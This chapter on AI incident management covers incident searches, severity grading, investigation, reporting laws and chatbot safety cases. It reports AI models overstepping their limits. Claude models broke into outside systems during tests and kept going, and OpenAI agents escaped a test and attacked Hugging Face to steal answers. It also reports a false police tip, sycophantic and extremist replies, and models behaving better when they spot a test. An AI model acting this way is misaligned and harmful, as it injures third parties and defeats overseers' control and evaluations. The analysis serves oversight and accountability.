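Companies can also search stored transcripts for past incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident from January.

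Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A simple filter flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found nothing else as serious. The gap in the first search came to light only because an outside review was expected, which is a good argument for such reviews.

### Estimating how many users are in crisis

OpenAI has tried to measure hazardous conversations directly. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, it estimated how many of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of a crisis. The company said that month that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, which gives these approximate numbers:

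| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI worked with mental health clinicians to describe in detail what counts as each sign and what makes a reply to it good or bad. It then used those descriptions to analyse real traffic. It warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, because the signs are so rare that small differences in measurement have large effects.

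A company's estimate of how many users express suicidal intent can look accurate even when its measuring tool misclassifies many people. Suppose that 0.12% of 800 million users express suicidal intent and that the tool catches three-quarters of them, or 0.09% of all users. If the tool also wrongly flags 0.06% of users, the company will report 0.15%. That total includes 480,000 people who were not in crisis and leaves out 240,000 who were. It may be good enough for deciding how many staff to assign to the problem, but the flags would be a poor basis for contacting individual users.

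The estimates also show only how many people were in danger when they used ChatGPT, not how many received a bad reply or came to harm. OpenAI reported that an updated model gave undesirable replies 65% to 80% less often, depending on the type of conversation, but without the number before the update, readers can't work out how many remained. Clinicians who graded sample replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often differ over what a bad reply is.

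Still, a company that waits for complaints has no estimate. OpenAI's figures gave its safety staff a reason to work on these conversations and let outsiders judge the scale of the problem.

### Grading severity

Web companies usually grade an outage by how many users it affects and for how long. A login failure that locks out 5% of users for an hour is serious on this scale, but a chatbot reply that persuades one person to stop taking insulin would not count at all. A chatbot company needs a separate scale for harm, on which a single conversation can receive the highest grade.

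A company also has to decide whether to grade an incident by what happened or by what could have happened. For example, on 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website that collects tips from the public. Anthropic had given the model the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and one of those pages was on the police site. The site's records show that the tip was marked as spam, and it never reached the police.

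Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the case with others that had "minimal real-world impact". The police pointed out that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". The impact was minimal, but only because a spam filter that Anthropic did not control caught the tip. Had the tip got through, detectives might have questioned an innocent person or given a family false hope. A company that grades incidents by their results will always rank near misses like this one lowest.

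An incident's grade affects how quickly anyone acts on it. Anthropic first searched its transcripts for incidents as serious as the break-ins and looked for milder ones only after finding none (Rijo, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, 2026). That order was sensible, but it probably contributed to the delay in Philadelphia. Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police called the delay of over two months "unacceptable" (The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, 2026).

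### Containment

Outage practice is most useful at this step. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. When Grok began praising Hitler on 8 July 2025, xAI turned off its replies that afternoon. In October 2026 Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Neither company had to understand the cause before it acted.

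Rolling back a faulty chatbot does not correct the advice it has already given. If it told users for two days that they could safely halve their blood pressure medicine, several thousand of them might still be taking the wrong dose after the rollback. A food company with a faulty product would announce a recall. The chatbot company could search its logs for the affected conversations and write to those users, as Anthropic notified the agencies whose websites Claude had touched.

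Writing to users reveals that the company has searched private conversations, and a partner or parent may see the message on a shared screen. A company would do better to decide the wording, and who can approve sending it, in advance.

### Investigation

An engineer can usually reproduce a software bug by repeating the steps that caused it, but a language model may answer the same message well nine times and dangerously the tenth. An investigator therefore has to replay the conversation many times with the exact model and system prompt the user had. Privacy rules can also make incidents harder to investigate. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 postmortem of three bugs that engineers could not readily examine conversations that users had not reported as feedback. The restriction protects users, but it made the bugs harder to find.

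A company's account of the cause can change as it investigates. According to GovTech (2026), Anthropic first described the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests as closer to a failure of testing infrastructure and procedures than of the model's alignment. This was a reasonable view, because the tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet and the models had been told that they were. Six weeks later, Anthropic described Claude's actions as misaligned, though narrow in scope. The company had found that its Mythos 5 model still attacked after a transcript was edited to make it clearer that the situation was real, so the infrastructure failure that gave the model access to real systems did not fully explain why it kept going.

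Outside investigators can test a company's explanation. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing Mythos 5 with open internet access and some safeguards off. On 28 July its security staff used conventional monitoring to detect unusual data leaving its research systems, and they discovered a failure of model behaviour in which AI agents had acted against real people and organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

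AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the case that October. AISI examined why the model had attacked, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had trained the model, so they had different interests to defend. This makes their agreement that the model's behaviour was part of the problem more convincing than either organisation's account alone. Few consumer chatbot incidents get a second investigation, because only the company has the records.

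### Applying CAST to Grok's failure

Investigators using CAST, the method Google used on its misnamed cities, ask why each control that should have prevented an incident was ineffective. The Grok incident is a good case to try it on because xAI had announced new controls only weeks earlier.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

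At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI released an update that made Grok likely to echo extremist posts. xAI noticed the problem the next morning and turned off Grok's replies at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update. On 12 July, xAI said the root cause was a change to code "upstream" of the bot, independent of the language model. The change had restored outdated instructions for Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending the politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to be engaging.

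CAST would take that explanation as a starting point and go through the controls:

- **Review of changes.** The May rule was aimed at employees who bypass review. xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised, so it may have gone through review properly. A reviewer who checks a code change may not see which instructions it reactivates, or how Grok will behave with them.
- **Testing.** After the incident, xAI experimented with the instructions to identify the ones responsible. It could have run a similar experiment before release by giving the updated bot a set of extremist posts to answer. The statement mentions no such test.
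- **Monitoring.** A team that watches around the clock should have been on duty overnight. An investigator would ask what it saw, whom it could call, and whether it was allowed to turn Grok off.
- **Instructions.** Someone at xAI had once thought it a good idea to tell Grok to match the tone of other people's posts. xAI found that the instructions led Grok to set aside its values in order to be engaging. CAST would ask what the authors of the instructions were trying to achieve and why nobody had ranked safety above engagement.

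The two explanations lead to different repairs. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new prompt, which would stop this fault from recurring. The CAST questions suggest testing with hostile posts before every change and giving monitors the authority to act overnight. Those repairs would also help if someone added a new, badly worded instruction.

This analysis relies on xAI's public statements. A proper CAST investigation would include interviews with the reviewers and the monitoring team, who might have good explanations. For example, the monitors may have raised the alarm at midnight and been unable to reach anyone.

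### What the companies disclosed

The disclosures by xAI and Anthropic differ most in who noticed the problem and how long it took:

| Disclosure | Who noticed | Timing | Cause the company named | Changes announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, May 2025 | Users, who posted examples on X | Explanation one day after the change | Unauthorised change to the prompt | Published prompts, stricter review, constant monitoring |
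| xAI, July 2025 | xAI, with reports from users | Live for 16 hours; explanation four days later | Update that revived old instructions | Old code removed, system restructured, new prompt published |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Users | First bug lasted a month; postmortem 43 days after it began | Three infrastructure bugs | More sensitive tests, including on live systems; better debugging tools |
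| Anthropic, October 2026 | Mostly Anthropic, by searching transcripts | Police told of the false tip after 81 days | Mostly "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping | Changes to training; no live internet access in internal tests until new monitoring proves reliable |

Anthropic's 2025 postmortem is the most detailed, and Willison welcomed it for that reason. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. The postmortem is also the closest to an ordinary outage report, so Anthropic could be frank about its servers without discussing whether anyone had been harmed.

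The October 2026 report covers more worrying behaviour and gives fewer numbers. Rijo notes that it leaves out how many incidents Anthropic found, how many transcripts it reviewed and how often the behaviour occurred. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the four kinds of incident came from a thousand transcripts, which would be alarming, or from a hundred million, which might be reassuring. The named cause, "persistence", also fits the model that gets around a fee to reach a database better than it fits the false tip, where the model's task was to invent something to do on a web page and then do it.

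All four disclosures concern problems that outsiders could see or that affected organisations might discover. Grok posted its replies in public, programmers could see Claude's bad code, and the Philadelphia police had the tip in their records. The police issued their own press release on the day Anthropic published its report. The report mentions the release in a note at the end but leaves most of the other organisations unnamed. None of the disclosures describes a private conversation that harmed the user, so the table provides little evidence about how common such harm is. It also provides little evidence about companies that published nothing. A company that searches its transcripts and reports what it finds will also look worse than a competitor that never searches.

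### What a lawsuit revealed

Lawsuits bring out a different set of incidents because plaintiffs choose the cases. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The details below are their allegations, which OpenAI disputes.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. According to his parents, nothing in the system ended the conversations or alerted anyone who could help. They also allege that OpenAI cut safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he was using, to one week to launch it ahead of a Google product.

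On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a post, *Helping people when they need it most*, which acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The complaint's account of one user points to a different failure. If the allegation about the flags is correct, OpenAI had a working detector but did not respond adequately to its results. Training the model to handle long conversations better would not fully fix that. The service would also need a rule for what to do when one user's flags increase tenfold in four months.

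OpenAI's weekly estimates can't reveal this kind of pattern either. They give the number of users who show signs of a crisis in a given week, so a user whose condition worsens every week for months is counted each week the same way as someone who has one bad night.

In its court response, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still write dangerous replies. Investigators would need the whole conversation, and each side has a reason to quote selectively from it.

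Court records also have a selection bias. A family has to find the conversation, suspect that it mattered and persuade a lawyer to take the case. Deaths are more likely to lead to a lawsuit than a ruined marriage or a month of untreated mania. The records also arrive late. Raine's parents sued more than four months after he died, and in between OpenAI released and withdrew a sycophantic update to the model he had used.

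### Follow-up

After an outage, a web team typically gives each repair an owner and a deadline, and tests that the original fault no longer occurs. A repair to a chatbot is less permanent, because the company may replace the model within months and the new one can bring back the behaviour that the repair removed. To check that a repair lasts, the company has to keep the conversation that went wrong and replay it on every later version, with variations so that the model can't just learn the right answer to one example.

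Anthropic set a useful precedent by keeping its internal tests off the internet until its new monitoring works, because the inconvenience lasts until someone shows that the fix is effective. The company says its new tool blocked every case in the October report, but this is a minimum requirement, since the developers could study those cases in advance. Incidents they had never seen would be a harder test, and Anthropic may soon have some because it is still searching its transcripts.

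## Reporting incidents to authorities

xAI and Anthropic largely chose for themselves what to disclose about their chatbots' failures. A carmaker or a maker of heart valves has less choice, because the law sets which incidents it must report, to whom and how soon. In the United States, AI developers have no broad duty of this kind under federal law, as Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain. California, New York and the European Union have passed reporting rules of their own. The American ones are mainly about catastrophes, and most of the harm a chatbot is likely to do is on a smaller scale.

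### What a reporting system needs

A company first has to know which events it must report. US medical device rules require a manufacturer to report a death or serious injury that its product may have caused or contributed to. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody but would probably cause either if it happened again. If the insulin chatbot described earlier mistook a husband's weight for his wife's and she noticed in time, the company might still have to file a report.

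Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, has required companies to report certain crashes if the car's automated system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The company doesn't have to decide whether the software was to blame. A chatbot company can't easily copy this rule, because it rarely knows what happened to a user after a conversation.

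What counts as a reportable incident can remain unsettled for years. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022 and that the term still had no settled definition four years later.

Reporting rules also set deadlines. Device manufacturers generally have 30 days to report an incident, or five working days if the danger calls for urgent action. Under the version of NHTSA's order that took effect in June 2025, companies had five days to report the most serious crashes and could report lesser ones monthly. The reporting period starts when the company learns of the event, so a company that never looks for incidents may never face a deadline. Device rules reduce this problem by requiring manufacturers to investigate complaints and hospitals to report deaths separately.

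Someone also has to be able to analyse the reports. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, but many events are never reported to it. In 1986, GAO found that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of their device problems to the FDA and were less likely to report the more serious ones. Four years later, Congress made reporting by hospitals compulsory.

Crash reports have gaps too. In the first ten and a half months of NHTSA's order, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and 273 of the cars were Teslas. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they sent it crash data automatically, while some other carmakers had to wait for a customer to complain. The company with the best detection could therefore look the most dangerous. Despite Tesla's automatic data, many of its reports arrived months late, and NHTSA opened an inquiry in August 2025. Cruise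 paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty because its reports omitted that a pedestrian had been dragged.

People who report incidents need protection from punishment, and the findings have to reach others who could make the same mistake. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

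### The rules for AI

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers companies that train "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for the second duty. California has a separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243.

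| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device rules | Death or serious injury the device may have contributed to; malfunctions likely to cause one if repeated | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent | FDA | Public database | Seizure, injunction or fines |
| US automated vehicle order (2025 version) | Crashes soon after automation was in use, above set levels of harm or damage | 5 days for the most serious; monthly for others | NHTSA | Public, with some details withheld | Daily fines |
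| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, if imminent | Exempt from public records law; yearly anonymised summary | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | State government | Exempt from public records law | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
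| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National authority | Confidential | Set by member states |
| EU AI Act and code, most capable general-purpose models | A similar list, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office | Confidential | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
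| California SB 243 | Yearly number of referrals to crisis services, and the company's protocols | Yearly from July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention | Published | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

SB 53's penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For the smallest company in that group, the maximum fine for hiding an incident is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under the act.

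### One user under each rule

Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder talks to a general assistant every night for six weeks. She writes that her medication dulls her mind, and the assistant increasingly agrees. She stops taking it, becomes manic and spends three weeks in hospital. On 1 March her sister finds the conversations and sends them to the company that provides the assistant and trained its model.

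The FDA's reporting rule for medical devices probably doesn't apply, because the company makes no medical claims for the assistant. If it did apply, the company would have until 31 March to report her injury. The vehicle order doesn't apply either.

SB 53 doesn't appear to require a report. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or a model that evades control. The law's four kinds of critical safety incident include actual harm from such a risk, theft or alteration of model weights (the numbers that make up a model) that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater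 catastrophic risk.

The remaining kind is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", which has no minimum number of victims. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, but the phrase more naturally describes a model that acts against its developer's instructions or escapes its restrictions than one answering messages in an ordinary app. A lawyer for the woman might still argue that the company had lost control of a model that encouraged her to abandon her treatment. New York's RAISE Act uses similar wording, so the result there would probably be the same.

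In Europe, the reporting rule for general-purpose models would probably apply to a general assistant, though the rule for high-risk systems normally would not. Under the code of practice, companies should report serious harm to a person's mental or physical health if they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model led to it. The company would have until 16 March to report, or 11 March if the woman had died. It could argue that her illness explains the relapse, but the conversations would make a link to the model hard to dismiss.

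California's companion chatbot law might apply, because it covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Companies and regulators may disagree about whether that describes a general assistant. Even if the law applies, the yearly report would not include her time in hospital, because it counts how often the chatbot referred users to a crisis service. Showing her a helpline four times would add four to the total. A company whose chatbot missed every crisis would report zero, which could look like a good result.

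Therefore, only the European rule for general-purpose models is likely to lead to a report about her, and only because her sister wrote to the company.

A better rule for chatbots could use the same reporting trigger as medical device rules, but it would have to handle the volume of reports. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent each week. If 1% of them received a dangerous reply, and each counted as a near miss, OpenAI alone would file more than 600,000 reports a year. A regulator could ask for individual reports of deaths and serious injuries, and quarterly totals for the rest. The FDA already accepts summaries of many device malfunctions.

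### The first test of SB 53

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

This attack was much closer than the woman's case to what the law's authors had in mind, but a state emergency official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, blamed the governor's choice of a narrower law over an earlier bill. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it far from clear whether the California, New York or Illinois definitions cover the attack.

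The text of SB 53 helps explain the uncertainty. The attack could not count as a harmful loss of control because nobody died or was injured. The deception category requires no injury, but it requires a model to deceive its own developer, and it excludes behaviour during a test designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI had designed a test of hacking, and lawyers could dispute whether it was also a test of deception.

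OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and notified the EU authorities. It has since asked California to strengthen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. In November the state recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These proposals aren't binding yet.

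Reporting an incident to the government would not guarantee a good investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort it. Emergency services are used to floods and wildfires, so they would need AI specialists to judge a company's explanation of why its model deceived it.

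### Are there any reports yet?

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but no report filed under it is public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal where companies and members of the public can submit reports. The law exempts these reports from public records requests because the legislature found that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

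The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting on 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official listing, shows none filed early. The first summary may not contain much. If the office has reviewed only one or two incidents, it will struggle to describe them usefully without identifying the company. If it has reviewed none, readers won't know whether no serious incidents occurred or the definition was too narrow to include them.

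The summary goes to the governor and the legislature. SB 53 also lets officials share individual reports with other parts of government, but it creates no channel for warning other developers. A company could report a dangerous failure on time and fix its own model while competitors' models still had the same fault, much as United's warning never reached TWA.

### Federal demands

The White House has asked AI developers to disclose incidents faster, but no statute backs the request. After Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model had filed visa applications on a live government website, the president's new AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force then put a senior defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process.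 Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to hand over documents. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. By autumn 2026 it was also investigating leading AI developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is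 demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

The FTC can subpoena records of incidents that no reporting law covers, including the woman's if the company kept her sister's message. But the FTC chooses whom to investigate and when, and it looks for violations of the law. It does not receive regular, comparable reports from every company, which an engineer would need to notice a recurring failure.

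### What the public databases count

Two public collections partly fill the gap. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group together published reports about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news articles.

Incident databases are useful for learning what kinds of harm occur. Stanley and Lettie used a public one to draw up their categories of chatbot risk. The code of practice also lists incident databases among the places where a company can look for incidents involving its own model.

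The databases' counts are weak evidence of how common the harm is. If the number of chatbot entries doubles in a year, chatbots may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may be using them, or newspapers may have assigned more reporters to the subject. The databases also don't record how many conversations went well, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. The woman in the example would appear only if her family spoke to a journalist or went to court. Comparisons between companies are particularly unreliable because a famous company's failures are more likely to make the news than a small one's.

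### Would companies be less candid?

Companies have reason to fear that an incident report will be used against them. After OpenAI made the Hugging Face attack public, California's attorney general opened an investigation, served a subpoena and, in November 2026, sued. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that writing less down is safer, and engineers who expect a court to read a postmortem may leave out the most useful information.

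The lawsuit supports the objection less than it seems to. The attorney general is suing over the security failures, and OpenAI could not have counted on secrecy, because Hugging Face was the victim and outside investigators also made details public. The objection is stronger for private conversations, where the company may hold the only evidence. But without a duty to report, the public is also least likely to find out about those cases. Mandatory reporting at least makes it legally risky for a company to stay silent.

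Aviation has done the most to encourage candid reporting. After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports, and it has since received more than two million. NASA removes identifying details, publishes the reports in a searchable database and sends out safety alerts. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way.

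The scheme has limits even in aviation. It does not protect anyone who breaks a rule deliberately, commits a crime or has an accident. The confidential reports supplement compulsory ones, and airlines must still notify investigators of accidents immediately. Because confidential reporting is voluntary, NASA's totals cannot show how often a mistake occurs.

A reporting system like NASA's would also be harder to run for AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies train frontier models, so an unusual incident could reveal which company reported it. The protection is also designed for individuals, such as a pilot who admits to misreading an altitude and wants to keep their licence. A company that admits its chatbot contributed to a death may face hundreds of similar lawsuits, and exempting it from liability in exchange for a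 report would take compensation away from the people it harmed.

A confidential channel would fit better, because a reviewer who reads flagged conversations, or an engineer who thinks a safeguard has stopped working, could report the problem to a body with no power to punish. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and mainly when they disclose a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A moderator worried about one suicidal user would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

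Lawmakers could also copy a provision from the device rules, under which a report to the FDA is not necessarily an admission that the product caused the harm. A chatbot company could then report the woman's case by the deadline while disputing why she stopped her medication. Her lawyers could still use the conversations themselves as evidence.

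## Safety cases for chatbots

In a safety case, a company argues, with evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike an incident report, it is written before anything has gone wrong. The UL 4600 standard calls for a safety case for every driverless car, and Waymo has developed its own approach to writing them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI models also write them, for their own decisions and for regulators.

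### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), that a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. The argument is the easiest part for companies to leave out. If a company publishes forty test scores without one, readers have to work out for themselves whether the scores show that the product is safe.

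The writers usually divide the top claim into sub-claims until each is small enough to support with specific evidence. They also state their assumptions and list the doubts, called **defeaters**, that would defeat the case if correct.

The swimming pool manager, for example, claims that two lifeguards are enough for sixty swimmers, and cites response times from staged drownings. One defeater is that the lifeguards knew a drill was coming. The manager can answer it by staging drownings without warning. If the lifeguards then respond too slowly, the manager has to hire a third or let fewer people swim.

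### A case for users in crisis

Suppose a company wants to claim that its assistant rarely gives harmful answers to users in crisis. The words "rarely", "harmful" and "in crisis" all need definitions, so the top claim of this fictional case is longer:

> Version 7 of the assistant gives a harmful answer in fewer than 1 in 100,000 English conversations in which adults in the United States show signs of suicidal intent.

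The company counts an answer as harmful if it encourages or assists suicide, or if it leaves the user without a usable route to human help. These definitions come from the hazard analysis. Four sub-claims support the top claim:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The company knows the main ways an answer can be harmful | Hazard analysis, checked by crisis line staff and against past incidents | A kind of harm that nobody listed |
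| 2. Version 7 gives harmful answers in fewer than 1 in 100,000 of these conversations | 300,000 test conversations without a harmful answer | The tests are easier than real conversations, or the graders miss harmful answers |
| 3. The human help it offers is available | Test calls to each helpline at different hours | A helpline closes after the test calls |
| 4. The company will notice and act if harmful answers become more common | Weekly reviews of real conversations; a practice rollback | Warnings pile up and nobody has the job of reading them |

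The second sub-claim gives the number, but it depends on the first, because graders count only the harms they know to look for. If their instructions mention suicide encouragement and methods but not farewell letters, they will pass an assistant that helps a suicidal parent write one to each child.

The fourth sub-claim is about the company rather than the model. AISI writes that a full safety case would need arguments about the company, for instance that it has a suitable safety culture and staff with the right training. OpenAI overruled its testers in April 2025, so a company would have to show both that it employs good testers and what happens when they object.

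### How many tests are enough

A chatbot can pass every test and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Statisticians commonly rule out any rate at which all *n* tests would pass less than 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, they can rule out rates above roughly 3/*n*, which is called the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

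If the fictional assistant has a million such conversations a week, as ChatGPT plausibly does, the bound works out as follows:

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Harmful conversations a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The company therefore needs about 300,000 tests without a failure to support its claim, and even then the assistant could fail ten people a week, or 520 a year. The real number might be much lower, but the tests cannot show that. Managers also have to decide whether ten a week is acceptable, which is a value judgement that testing cannot settle.

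A single harmful answer among the 300,000 raises the bound to about 1 in 63,000. The company would then need about 474,000 tests in total, with no other failure. It can't just correct the answer and rerun the same tests, because it would have adjusted the model to pass them.

Grading mistakes also weaken the bound that the tests can support. If graders recognise only half of the harmful answers, a clean run of 300,000 tests supports a bound of 1 in 50,000. Clinicians would need 10,000 hours to grade all the conversations at two minutes each, so the company would probably use another language model instead. It would then have to show how often that model misses harmful answers by comparing its grades with those of clinicians, who often disagree with each other.

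### Why test conversations differ from real ones

The formula assumes that the tests resemble a random sample of real conversations. Suppose 5% of real crisis conversations last more than 100 messages, and the assistant fails in 1 in 1,000 of those but never in shorter ones. Its overall failure rate is then 5 in 100,000, or 50 harmful conversations a week. If the company tested only short conversations, it would see no failures, whether it ran 300,000 tests or three million.

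The tests also have to be independent. A team might write 3,000 conversations and run each one 100 times because a model's answers vary. That makes 300,000 tests, but if the assistant's failures depend mostly on the situation, they provide little more evidence than 3,000 would. The bound on the failure rate could then be closer to 1 in 1,000.

Real transcripts are more representative, but they record how people responded to the old model. A user who gets a warmer reply from the new model may disclose more, which would change the rest of the conversation. Reading the transcripts also intrudes on people at their most vulnerable. A simulated user avoids both problems, but only if it behaves like a real person in despair.

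A company needs deliberately difficult tests to find a chatbot's failures, and a separate, representative set to estimate how common those failures are. GPT-5.6 Sol gave unacceptable replies in nearly a tenth of OpenAI's difficult self-harm simulations, but real users do not necessarily receive such replies as often.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its risk assessment. An assistant that can tell a simulated crisis from a real one may behave better in tests than with users, however many tests the company runs.

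### When the model changes

All this evidence concerns version 7. Further training may alter any of the model's answers, so the company can't assume version 8 has the same failure rate. A company that ran 300,000 tests on each version and updated its model as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o would run about 1.5 million tests a year.

A developer could reuse some of the evidence from an earlier version's safety case if it had a good argument that the two versions behave alike. The test calls to helplines would still be valid, and so would most of the hazard analysis. But OpenAI expected the effects of its April 2025 update to be subtle, and they were not, so a developer's belief that a change is minor is poor evidence that it is.

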